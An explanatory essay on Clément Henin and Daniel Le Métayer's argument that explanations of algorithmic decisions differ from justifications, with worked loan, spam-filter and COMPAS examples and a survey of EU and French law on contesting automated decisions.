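# Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer on justifying and contesting algorithmic decisions

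## Automated decisions, the right to an explanation and the authors' earlier work

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or recommends one to a human decision-maker. Lenders, courts, hospitals, universities and welfare agencies use such systems. The person affected, called the decision subject, usually sees the result but little of what led to it. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists and lawmakers have mostly responded by asking for explanations, meaning information that helps someone understand how a system works or why it gave a particular result. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, of the French computer science institute Inria, argued in papers of 2020 and 2021 that explanations are not enough. Someone may understand exactly how a system refused them a loan without knowing whether the refusal was right. Henin and Le Métayer wanted operators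 to justify decisions, by which they mean giving reasons based on a standard outside the system, such as a law or a policy. They also wanted decision subjects to have a practical way to contest decisions.

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a lender whose model estimates the probability that an applicant will not repay, based on their income, job, debts and credit history. The lender refuses the loan if the estimate is above a fixed threshold. The model's average output is 0.4. For one applicant, a low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives 0.8 and a refusal. That sum is already an explanation, of the kind produced by a widely used method called SHAP.

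In other cases the software only produces a score and a human decides. France's family benefits agency, the Caisse d'allocations familiales, scores households for the likelihood of welfare fraud, using a statistical model it trained on past investigations and overpayments. According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), the system scores 13 million households, and the agency flags about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation. In October 2024 civil society groups attacked the system as discriminatory and ineffective. In some US jurisdictions, judges see a score from COMPAS, a proprietary system that uses questionnaire answers to predict whether a defendant will commit further crimes. Judges are free to ignore the score. How much a human is involved in a decision matters a good deal in law.

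### The authors and the study for the European Parliament

Henin came to the subject from the French civil service. On a personal web page, Henin describes a doctoral project at Inria, "Explainability of Algorithms", supervised by Le Métayer and Claude Castelluccia, another Inria researcher. Henin lists its topics as interactive explanations, the challenge and justification of automatic decisions, and the French system for allocating donor hearts. The papers on the page follow roughly that order. Henin and Le Métayer presented a framework for explanation methods at a workshop in 2019 and one for challenging decisions at another workshop in August 2020. They then published two journal articles, "Beyond explainability" in *AI & Society* and "A framework to contest and justify algorithmic decisions" in *AI and Ethics*. Henin also wrote an article alone for the French journal *Réseaux* on entrusting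 a vital decision to a machine. By October 2022 Henin was a rapporteur at the Cour des comptes, the national audit office.

Henin and Le Métayer's later argument depends on a distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it, which took shape in Le Métayer's earlier work on the law of algorithmic decision systems. *Algorithmic Decision Systems in the Health and Justice Sectors* (Desmoulin-Canselier and Le Métayer, 2018) did not yet separate the two clearly. It treated explanation and certification by an expert body as two ways to hold a system's makers to account. Certification meant justifying the system to experts and explanation meant justifying it to users, so explaining a result meant justifying it.

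A year later, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2019) distinguished the two ideas in *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, a study that the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, STOA, had requested from Inria. They thank Henin for comments on a draft. The study defines terms that other writers were using loosely. Transparency is the availability of the system's code, together with its design documents, its parameters and, where it learned from data, the data. An operator can be transparent in this sense without publishing anything, by opening the code to auditors only. Explainability is the availability of explanations, which have to add something beyond the system's own code and documents. An explanation may be operational (how the system actually works), logical (how results relate to inputs) or causal (what brought a result about). It may also be global, covering the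 whole system, or local, covering one result, like the sum for the loan applicant above.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer take their definition of accountability from the philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns. One party is accountable to another for its conduct if it must justify that conduct to the other and may face a sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate. Castelluccia and Le Métayer sum up the three ideas in the verbs "show", "explain" and "justify".

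Unlike transparency and explainability, accountability requires the operator to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements that apply to it. An operator can hand over source code, or describe how the inputs affect the output, and leave the reader to work out whether anything is wrong. Castelluccia and Le Métayer write that transparency and explainability may help people discover deficiencies but cannot guarantee that a system is reliable, secure or fair. They rank accountability above the other two for protecting individuals, and to achieve it they recommend impact assessments before deployment, audits, certification, and oversight agencies with the power to impose sanctions.

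Their notion of justification was still broad, though. They allowed that source code or a local explanation might serve as the "justification" that an accountable operator owes, depending on the requirement. They did not yet use the word in Henin and Le Métayer's later, narrower sense, which ties justification to a standard outside the system.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer's study discusses the dispute over COMPAS, a system that scores defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the system, relied on another measure of fairness, under which a high score should mean the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova then showed that a system cannot in general satisfy both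 criteria when the groups reoffend at different rates. Castelluccia and Le Métayer conclude that specialists can state the competing definitions clearly but that choosing between them is a political or ethical matter. If they are right, a complete account of how COMPAS calculates its scores would not settle the dispute.

### Explaining a black box

Henin and Le Métayer knew the limits of explanation methods because they had built some. They treat the system as a black box, analyzing it using only its inputs and outputs. Outsiders have no other option when an operator will not disclose the code.

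In *Towards a Generic Framework for Black-box Explanation Methods (Extended Version)*, Henin and Le Métayer split all such methods into two steps, which they call sampling (choosing which inputs to try on the system) and generation (building an explanation from the results). They use this split to classify the methods in the literature.

Their slides for a workshop at Etalab, the French government's data office (*ami-ia-2-atelier-3-9-juillet-2020*, 2020), use a spam filter as the example. The filter is a function F from X, the set of all possible emails, to Y, which has two values, spam and non-spam. The person asking for an explanation chooses its scope, which is a single email for a local explanation or a whole dataset for a global one. In this example, the scope is one email, a friendly line about being glad to attend an event, signed "Clément Henin, PhD student at Inria". The filter marks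 it as spam, and the person wants to know why.

For the sampling step, Henin and Le Métayer keep the body of the email and swap in signatures from other emails in the dataset. This gives four test emails:

| Signature | Filter's output |
|---|---|
| Clément Henin, PhD student at Inria | spam |
| Alan Turing | non-spam |
| Claude Shannon | non-spam |
| frank rosenblatt (no capitals) | spam |

In the generation step, they look for simple rules that reproduce the right-hand column. They score each candidate on simplicity, which is the number of rules, and fidelity, which is the share of test emails on which the candidate agrees with the filter. The first candidate has one rule, which classes an email as spam if its signature is longer than 20 characters. It misses the short lower-case signature, so it agrees with the filter on three emails out of four, a fidelity of 75%. A second candidate adds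 the rule "or if the signature has no capital letters", which raises fidelity to 100% but makes the explanation less simple.

Which explanation to offer depends on who is asking and why. This was the idea behind IBEX, the tool introduced in the slides. In *A Multi-layered Approach for Tailored Black-Box Explanations*, Henin and Le Métayer (2021) let users state their needs at different levels of abstraction, according to their expertise and motivation, and tried a proof of concept on two case studies. The slides list four kinds of user (technical expert, domain expert, auditor and lay user) and four aims (to improve the system, trust it, act on its result or challenge it).

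The toy example also shows how much an explanation depends on the choice of samples. All four emails have the same body, so no explanation built from them can show how the filter treats the body text. A fidelity of 100% on four emails is also weak evidence, because a rule that looked for a comma in the signature, rather than at its length, would fit them equally well. Better samples can fix problems like these. Henin and Le Métayer turned next to the kind of question that sampling cannot answer, such as whether a filter should block people for having long signatures.

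### What the law grants

French law recognised a right to contest automated reasoning decades before the current debate. Article 3 of the data protection act of 6 January 1978 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when its results were invoked against them. In the text in the French Sénat's papers for 1977–1978, Article 2 barred courts from basing a judgment of human behaviour on an automated personality profile, and administrations and private bodies from basing one solely on such a profile.

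The right was little used. The public law professor Noé Wagener traces its history in the proceedings of a 2022 conference, Réveillère's *Journée sur les algorithmes d'aide à la décision publique* (2023). The French data protection authority, the CNIL, first invoked Article 3 in 1982, over a computerised lottery for seats on a university council. In 1983 it predicted that the article might become "fundamental", and in 1986 it used the article to make a département and a town publish their scoring scales for social aid and social housing. By about 2000 it no longer mentioned the article. Parliament rewrote the provision in 2004. From then on, only natural persons could use it, only for the processing of personal data, and only once someone had taken a decision with legal effects based on that processing. The new text also replaced the "reasoning used" with the "logic" underlying the processing,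 and barred disclosure that infringed copyright.

A 2016 law restored part of this by requiring French administrations to tell people when an individual decision rests on algorithmic processing and to give them the rules on request. The duty also covers decisions that humans make with a system's help, and Castelluccia and Le Métayer note that the implementing decree requires disclosure of the criteria and their weight in the person's own case. Wagener still considers the law a retreat from 1978, because it binds only administrations and has many exceptions. One is the security of government computer systems, which administrations now invoke on a massive scale. The passage Wagener quotes also grants a right to know but leaves out the word "contest". In Réveillère's proceedings, Caroline Gabez, of the commission that hears complaints about access to public documents, adds that administrations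 face no sanction for breaching these duties and that few people bring such cases.

In the European Union the main provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

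The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, which guides interpretation but is not binding, and not in Article 22 itself. For years legal scholars disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied that it did. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the regulation elsewhere requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", and that this must amount to some kind of explanation. Castelluccia and Le Métayer agree with Selbst and Powles, because a right to contest a decision is useless to people who cannot find out how it was made. Both camps saw a weakness in Article 22's restriction to "solely" automated decisions. If a token human signature is enough to take a decision outside the article, it protects few people. Desmoulin-Canselier and Le Métayer point out that most systems sold to doctors and courts are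 decision aids, to which the article does not apply.

The EU's Court of Justice settled a large part of the dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so that they could contest the result. Providing a formula or a detailed description of every computing step would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. This is a strong right to an explanation, but it does not oblige the company to show that refusing the customer was reasonable.

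Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. People significantly affected by a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies by agentliability-eu, explains that this duty falls on the organisation that used the system, not on its developer. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except safety components in critical infrastructure.

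It is unclear when the right starts to apply. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, specifies that the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and the developer's duty to supply the information the user organisation would need for its explanation. A decision subject who invoked Article 86 before December 2027 could expect a dispute over both points.

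These texts don't specify what an agency should build. Schmude and colleagues observe that EU law can be read as providing explanations so that people can contest decisions, but that it has no guidelines for turning those provisions into system requirements. The law also doesn't specify whether an explanation should be global or local, or whether it should come before or after the decision. The courts couldn't cope if everyone with a right to contest used it, so agencies, companies, standards bodies and civil society groups will largely decide what the rights mean in practice.

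Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design for about 90 minutes each. They presented the French welfare-fraud score and asked what the experts would advise a fictional claimant whom the system had flagged, and what they would advise the agency. The experts distinguished contesting a decision in court from contesting it through other channels, and individual action from collective action. They also warned that neither explanation nor contestation achieves much if the policy behind the system is flawed. Fourteen interviews cannot show how widely specialists share that view, but it does point to a gap in the legislation. Tajouri and colleagues searched the GDPR and the AI Act for a duty to justify decisions and found no explicit one in either.

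## Why an explanation does not show that a decision is good

*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records organisations should keep of their decisions, summarises the thesis of Henin and Le Métayer's "Beyond explainability". According to this summary, justifiability and contestability are the key requirements for an algorithmic decision system to be legitimate, and an explanation is a different kind of thing from a justification.

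Tajouri and colleagues report definitions that distinguish an explanation from a justification. An explanation transfers knowledge from the system to the person who receives it. It is descriptive, because it is an account of how the system works or what led to a result, and intrinsic, because it concerns the system itself. A justification is normative, because it is a claim that a result is good, and extrinsic, because that claim has to rest on a reference outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm.

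In everyday speech, people do not always distinguish explanations from justifications. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of a parent who demands an explanation from a child who threw a rock at a window. The parent wants to know why the child thought it acceptable, not how the child bent down, picked up the rock and judged the distance. In Henin and Le Métayer's terms, the parent is asking for a justification.

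A system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions effectively. An operator could provide justifications without making its system contestable, for example by citing the relevant law in every refusal and accepting no replies. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the decision was correct and asks what to change to get a different result, while someone contesting it thinks it was wrong. Some explanations help only with recourse. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant that 100 euros more in monthly income would secure the loan. The applicant now knows how to meet the lender's threshold, but not who set it or whether it is reasonable.

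### The argument

An explanation succeeds once the recipient understands how the system reached its result. To call the result good, someone has to compare it with a standard that comes from outside the system. Even if designers program a legal rule into the system, the rule's authority comes from the legislature, not the code. A person can therefore have a complete and accurate explanation of a decision without knowing whether the decision was right.

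One objection is that people judge decisions from explanations all the time. If a bank disclosed that it marked applicants down for their religion, people would condemn it without further argument. Selbst and Barocas write in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people usually get from the description to the verdict by relying on intuition, without acknowledging it. Someone who reads the bank's disclosure already believes that religious discrimination is wrong and applies that norm without noticing.

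Selbst and Barocas think intuition is a poor way to evaluate machine learning, because people often value these systems for finding statistical relationships that defy it. For example, the spam filter in Henin and Le Métayer's slides blocks emails whose signatures are longer than 20 characters. This rule sounds silly, but spammers might really write long signatures, so we can't tell by intuition whether it is a good one.

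Selbst and Barocas recommend asking how a model's developers built it as well as how it works. That would help the loan applicant, who might learn why the lender chose its threshold. Tajouri and colleagues have a similar category, the norm-oriented explanation, which reports the norms that designers actually followed. Such an explanation still only describes what the designers did, and they may have followed a bad norm or misapplied a good one.

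*Argumentation and explanation in the law* challenges the claim that explanations and justifications differ in kind. On this view, a judge's justification of a ruling and an observer's explanation of it can contain exactly the same reasons. They differ in purpose, since the judge endorses the reasons and the observer only reports that the judge does. This seems right for decisions people make for reasons, and it extends to software that applies a written rule. If a benefits agency's program refuses a claim because the claimant's income is above the statutory limit, the same sentence explains the refusal and largely justifies it. The account fits a statistical model less well. The weights in a credit score describe correlations in past data, and a bank that endorses them has still not said why it is fair to refuse someone because of them.

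### Bad decisions with good explanations, and the reverse

Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program that manages a queue for donor organs. It uses socially accepted factors and weighs them properly, except that it reduces a patient's likelihood of fair allocation by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone can understand this program completely, and understanding it gives them a reason not to trust it. The explanation is useful because without it, people might not find out about the car rule. But the rule is wrong because a patient's car should not affect who gets an organ, and that norm is not part of the program.

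In real systems the fault may be much harder to see. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm ranked patients by their predicted medical costs. Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. An accurate account of how the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed this. The researchers had to use medical need as the standard and compare the scores with data on patients' health.

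Whether a decision is good can also depend on the norm used to judge it, even when the explanation stays the same. In another of Babic and colleagues' examples, 100 patients are waiting for a kidney. Fifty are black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and fifty are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The system ranks the white patients 1 to 50 and Tom, a black patient, 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place. If kidneys should go to the patients who would gain the most years of life from them, they are probably right. But a rule of treating the sickest first could produce the same queue, and some people would defend that rule. If the hospital truthfully tells Tom that the system ranks patients by how ill they are, he has a full explanation, but it doesn't show whether that is the right way to allocate kidneys.

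A decision can also be sound when nobody can fully explain it. Doctors have used paracetamol for decades, though researchers still do not completely understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues argue that people trust such medicines because of institutions such as clinical trials and a regulator that the public believes cares about safety. On this view, a hospital could defend its use of a black-box algorithm with good evidence that it works and a morally acceptable account of who benefits and who is harmed.

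The comparison works better for a system than for a single decision. Trials can show that a drug is a good treatment in general without showing that it was right for a particular patient. Someone who contests a decision often claims to be an exception, and a system's good record is only partial evidence against that claim.

### Is explanation unnecessary?

Babic and colleagues go further than Henin and Le Métayer. They hold that explanation is unnecessary as well as insufficient, and that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

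Henin and Le Métayer base this claim on a philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which show that the act was right. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him the result, and he can't be bothered to see a doctor. This fully explains why John donated but does not justify the donation, because a doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

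Babic and colleagues think that explanation methods for black boxes are supposed to give motivating reasons but fail to do so. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one person's case. A straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, so two applicants whom the same black box refused may receive different accounts of what mattered. This criticism is separate from Henin and Le Métayer's argument, which would hold even if every explanation were perfect.

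Babic and colleagues use the courts to argue that motives can be set aside. An American appeals judge reviews the quality of the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what really moved that judge, even if the appeals judge suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police. The analogy is of limited help because the law does not always ignore motives. Judges have to withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest, and a discrimination claim may depend on why an employer really dismissed someone.

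Some justifications also depend on how a decision was made. Babic and colleagues allow that Tom's place in the queue might be justifiable if the hospital had assigned places at random. But a fair lottery would put all fifty white patients ahead of all fifty black patients only about once in 10^29 draws. Tom would want evidence that the hospital had held a lottery before he accepted this defence, and that evidence would be an explanation.

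Someone contesting a decision may need to know how the system reached it, even if the decision appears to meet the right standard, because a justification can hide the real motive. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company whose automated hiring system rejects every applicant who lives outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says that it prefers to hire people who live nearby, to support the local economy and strengthen community ties. This responsible-sounding reason may hide a wish to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas.

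A rejected applicant who hears only the company's reason has little to challenge, but one who knows the actual rule can check whether the system also rejects people who live just as close in a poorer district. If it does, the company's reason does not support its rule. If the affluent neighbourhood is the only one nearby, the reason does support the rule, and the applicant has to appeal to a different norm, such as a ban on indirect discrimination. Either way, the applicant needs to know that the system used home addresses. *Record Sufficiency* makes the general point that nobody can contest a rule or an input that the organisation never recorded, though a good record does not by itself give anyone a right to contest.

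### Does a justification need an outside norm?

Tajouri and colleagues agree with Henin and Le Métayer that explanation and justification are different, but disagree with them about what a justification is. They deny that it has to refer to an external norm. They also hold that a person who gives a justification is seeking the recipient's agreement through argument. For this they draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement by exchanging reasons, and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument succeeds by winning over its audience.

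Tajouri and colleagues reasonably worry about relying on norms alone. A decision can comply with the law and still seriously harm someone, who may then see no reason to accept it. A justification can also succeed without citing any law, if it appeals to motives and values that the recipient shares. They call this the expressive model. They prefer the communicative model, in which the two sides exchange arguments and look for the best one, and they think it has particular strengths when the two sides' interests diverge.

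Henin and Le Métayer's definition allows a reply to both points. "External" means outside the system, and that includes a decision subject's own values. An appeal to shared values could count as a reference to an ethical norm, if "norm" is read broadly. As for agreement, people can accept bad reasons. If acceptance were enough, the company's claim about community ties would justify its hiring filter whenever applicants believed it.

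Tajouri and colleagues require that the recipient be able to endorse the reasons after proper deliberation, even if the result is unfavourable. But it is difficult to say what makes deliberation proper without a standard independent of the recipient's agreement.

The hiring filter is also a problem for Henin and Le Métayer. Their definition of justification requires a norm that supports the result, but that norm need not be the operator's real reason. A company could therefore justify a decision in their sense while concealing its motive. Their best protection against this is contestability, because a rejected applicant who can challenge the decision can point to a norm that the company left out.

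Lenders can cite their own credit policies, but applicants may reasonably ask why they should accept those policies as the standard. Reuben Binns, whose definition of accountability Castelluccia and Le Métayer later adopted, proposed a test for which norms should count in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). He drew on an ideal of democratic politics found in Habermas and John Rawls. As Tajouri and colleagues summarise it, operators should base their justifications on standards of evidence and value that all members of a democratic society can reasonably accept. A particular applicant's refusal to accept such a standard does not defeat the justification. Binns's test would exclude a norm that favours one religion, but it is much less clear that it could settle whether to prioritise the sickest patient or the one who would live longest, because reasonable people hold both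 views.

### What to tell decision subjects

If this argument is right, people need different information from what explanation methods usually give them. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need transparency about a decision's rationale, as well as about the system, to contest it. They want designers of explainable AI to consider what normative information decision subjects should receive. The rejected job applicant, for example, would be told why the company cares about addresses as well as that it used them.

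Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, draw a similar conclusion from the legal debate over the GDPR. They think lawyers have spent too much effort on whether the regulation contains a right to explanation. They would first ask who is justifying what to whom, and then choose a form of explanation that suits the answer. For example, a regulator examining the hiring filter might need statistics on all the applicants, while one rejected applicant might need only the rule and the reason for it.

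Justifications take work, and Babic and colleagues do not think every automated decision needs one. Demanding them for each prediction in high-frequency trading would make no sense. They matter most for sensitive decisions and for distributing scarce resources, such as medical care. Requiring them there checks power, because a decision-maker who has to state a reason gives others something to criticise. It also makes society consider whether a rule has the effects people wanted. And a hospital that refuses to treat a patient may owe that patient a morally sensible account of the refusal, even if the account changes nothing. Babic and colleagues recognise that an organisation could also use justifications to placate people and suppress criticism.

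Henin and Le Métayer doubt that software should write the justifications, because a system trained on facts cannot determine which ethical principle should take priority. A survey cannot determine this either, because a whole population can agree on a practice that is wrong, such as slavery. For decisions that are neither trivial nor grave, they suggest a procedure like an appeal, in which people receive a justification only if they apply for one.

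## How a person challenges a decision in their framework

Henin and Le Métayer's framework lets people contest a decision by referring to norms outside the system. They developed it from their 2020 workshop paper into the *AI and Ethics* article. Its formal model, Algocate, provides an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision, according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König.

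Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but hard to put into practice. Someone has to write out all the norms behind a decision in a logical language and, because norms can conflict, rank the possible arguments by strength. A small example shows that both tasks are difficult.

### A refused loan

In this invented case, Marie earns 2,400 euros a month, and the loan she wants would bring her monthly debt repayments to 960 euros, or 40% of her income. The lender has a written rule that it refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 45%. Its model gives Marie a risk score above the lender's threshold, and the lender refuses her, explaining that two missed payments raised her score.

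If Marie did miss those payments, the explanation leaves her with little to dispute. More detail about the model might not help. *Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports an experiment by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, on credit decisions made with an algorithm's help. Participants who received more information about how the algorithm worked felt more confident about judging its decisions, but on average judged them worse.

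Marie could instead start from the lender's rule and point out that 40% is below the 45% ceiling. But the rule only requires the lender to refuse people above the ceiling. It doesn't require the lender to accept everyone below it, so Marie has shown that the rule doesn't support her refusal, but not that the refusal breaks the rule. To win on this point, she would need a further rule obliging the lender to accept anyone who meets a fixed list of conditions. A complete specification of the norms is so demanding because the lender would have to settle in advance what it should do in every case. Lenders often use statistical models because they can't write such a list.

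Marie could also appeal to past decisions, using the norm that a lender should treat similar people alike. Suppose the lender accepted 150 of the last 200 applicants with similar incomes and debts. An acceptance rate of 75% makes her refusal look unusual, but the lender also refused 50 of these people, perhaps for good reasons. She would need to know more about the applicants to tell whether she is more like those the lender accepted or those it refused.

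The lender might reply that it aims to keep defaults below 5% of its loans, and that 12% of past borrowers with two missed payments defaulted. This is a justification in Henin and Le Métayer's sense, because it appeals to a standard outside the model. Marie can object that the target applies to all the lender's loans together. If the lender has 1,000 loans and expects 40 defaults, its rate is 4%, and lending to her would raise it to about 4.01%. The lender can answer that it has to treat all applicants like Marie the same way. If it accepted 200 more people with a 12% risk, it would expect 64 defaults on 1,200 loans, or 5.3%, and miss its target. So the target supports refusing Marie only as part of a general policy on missed payments.

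Past practice now favours Marie, but the default target favours the lender. The refusal stands if the lender ranks the target above consistency with past practice, but Marie has a good case for getting the loan if it ranks consistency higher. So the outcome of her challenge may depend on a ranking that somebody drew up before she applied.

### Running the dispute as a dialogue

In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for such disputes based on formal argumentation, a branch of logic for working out which claims still hold when arguments conflict. The decision subject and a representative of the organisation take turns. The decision subject may challenge the input data, the algorithm as a whole or the particular result.

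The representative can open with a claim without a reason, for example that the lender should reject Marie's loan. If Marie asserts the opposite, this has the same effect as asking why, and the representative has to give a reason. Marie can then dispute the facts behind that reason or offer a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion. In one of Dignum and colleagues' examples, a lender tells an applicant that they cannot have a youth loan because they are over 18. The applicant replies that they are under 25 and unemployed. That reply wins if the loan's conditions make an exception for such people.

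Unsupported claims are the weakest arguments in this scheme. The strongest are based directly on the system's inputs, such as the date of birth on an identity card, although people can challenge these too if the record is wrong. The dialogue ends when one side has no adequate answer, and the appeal succeeds if that side is the organisation.

Dignum and colleagues published this as a proposal, in a conference track for early ideas. It would make Henin and Le Métayer's approach easier to use in one respect, because the two sides would only have to justify disputed points. Arguments would still have to be ranked. Dignum and colleagues fix the top and bottom of the ranking, leave the rest to the context, and accept that the ranking could itself be disputed.

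Someone also has to hear the appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which looks to administrative law for lessons, raises the possibility that an algorithmic review would produce the same decision. It normally would if Marie's lender ran the same data through the same model. A useful review needs either new evidence or a reviewer with the authority to depart from the model. Administrative law also provides an example of what the decision subject should receive. Someone entitled to appeal can request a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings on the important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. For Marie, that would mean the missed payments, the records that show them and the policy that makes them grounds for refusal.

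### Who chooses the norms

Dignum and colleagues point out that if software arbitrates or helps to arbitrate, the institution needs a strict list of allowed kinds of argument and evidence. A lender drafting that list could admit its own default target and exclude comparisons with past applicants. Marie would then lose even if the lender followed the procedure perfectly. Dignum and colleagues suggest that people should also be able to contest and audit the list.

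Freiesleben and colleagues take the decision-maker's own norms as given because the two sides settle most disputes by negotiation, without going to court, and a lender is more likely to give way if its own principles require it.

They define a correct decision in two ways. Let *y* be 1 if Marie would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. If the lender's principle is to lend to people who will repay, the "normatively correct" decision is *y*. The lender cannot observe *y* when it decides, so it relies on features *x*, such as her income and debts, and lends if the probability of repayment given those features, *p*(*x*), is above a threshold *τ*. A decision is "epistemically correct" if it follows from the true probability and Marie's true features. The lender's actual decision uses its model's estimate of the probability and the features in its files, and either may be wrong.

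Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead the lender to reverse its decision. One is an error in the features. Suppose the lender's files still list a loan of 190 euros a month that Marie has already paid off. Her monthly repayments would appear to be 1,150 euros, or 48% of her income, and the lender would refuse her under its own rule. Another is evidence that the model didn't use and that outweighs the evidence it did use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

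The third kind, predictive multiplicity, arises when several models are equally well supported by data and theory but make conflicting predictions about the same person. If some of them predict that Marie will repay, the lender has no good reason to rely on the one that predicts she won't. The conflict shows that the lender's grounds for refusing her were arbitrary, but not that she would repay.

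Marie can use all three without questioning the lender's aims, but not to argue that the 45% ceiling is too strict or that *τ* is too high. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people may contest such choices on ethical grounds, but leave those disputes aside.

Henin and Le Métayer's idea of a norm is broader, because it includes laws that bind the lender whether or not it agrees with them. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a lender that explains a refusal by saying it took the applicant's age into account, which is not a valid justification under anti-discrimination law. The lender would have to show more, such as a policy that borrowers must finish repaying before they retire. A lender that chose all the norms could leave the law out. The framework therefore needs some norms that the operator cannot remove, and someone else to decide which those are.

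### Past decisions as a standard

Using past decisions as the standard can repeat old discrimination in new cases, though it is attractive because nobody has to write the standard out as rules. Tajouri and colleagues note that credit scoring can discriminate against minority or low-income applicants, and that denying them credit can perpetuate poverty.

Suppose that 50 of the 200 applicants similar to Marie lived in a poor district, and that the lender accepted 10 of them and 140 of the other 150. If Marie lives in the poor district and the lender compares her only with the 50 applicants from there, the acceptance rate is 20% and her refusal looks normal. If it compares her with all 200, the rate is 75% and her refusal looks odd. The gap between 20% in the poor district and 93% elsewhere is also a reason to suspect discrimination, since these applicants had similar incomes and debts.

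Past decisions can help expose unequal treatment, but they are poor evidence that a decision was right. The lender could instead use repayment records, which show how loans turned out. But it has no such records for the people it refused, so if it wrongly refused almost everyone in the poor district, it has little data that could reveal the mistake.

### Justifications for opposite decisions

An operator may also be able to find a respectable reason for whatever it decides. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) used ProPublica's COMPAS data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to test how often this is possible. Of the 6,172 cases left after filtering, they treated 4,937 as public records and looked for justifications for decisions in the other 1,235.

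Each justification was a statement that people who shared one or two of a defendant's features, such as the charge or the number of previous convictions, had reoffended significantly more, or significantly less, than arrested people in general. Zhou and Joachims excluded age, sex and race, because using them in a justification would look unethical or illegal. They then searched every combination of the remaining features for statements that the public records supported.

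In 846 of the 1,235 cases, or 68%, they found a justification for rating the defendant high-risk and another for rating the same defendant low-risk. They also tested how well the method could defend four different decision systems:

| Decision system | Decisions with a usable justification |
|---|---|
| Perfect prediction of who reoffended | 92% |
| COMPAS's own ratings | 91% |
| Ratings based on race | 88% |
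| Random ratings | 83% |

A defendant who received a justification that checked out would have learned almost nothing about whether the system was accurate or racist.

Some of these justifications arise by chance, because anyone who tests enough groups will find a few that appear to differ from the average. Zhou and Joachims chose not to correct for this, because a defendant would not know how many groups the operator had tried. But opposite justifications can also both be true. For example, a defendant may have no juvenile convictions, which is associated with a lower risk, and many adult convictions, which are associated with a higher risk.

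Marie's lender could do the same thing. Suppose 20 of the 200 similar applicants had also missed two payments, and the lender accepted 5 of them. The acceptance rate for people like Marie is now 25% rather than 75%. Marie could narrow the group again, to people who had since paid what they owed, and perhaps get a higher rate. The two sides could continue until the group was too small to draw any conclusions from. One remedy is for the lender to choose the comparison group before it sees any applications.

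In Zhou and Joachims's first scenario, defendants cannot compare cases, and each sees only the justification the operator selected. Algocate would show them the other side too, because it generates evidence both for and against the decision. They would still need a way to decide which side was stronger.

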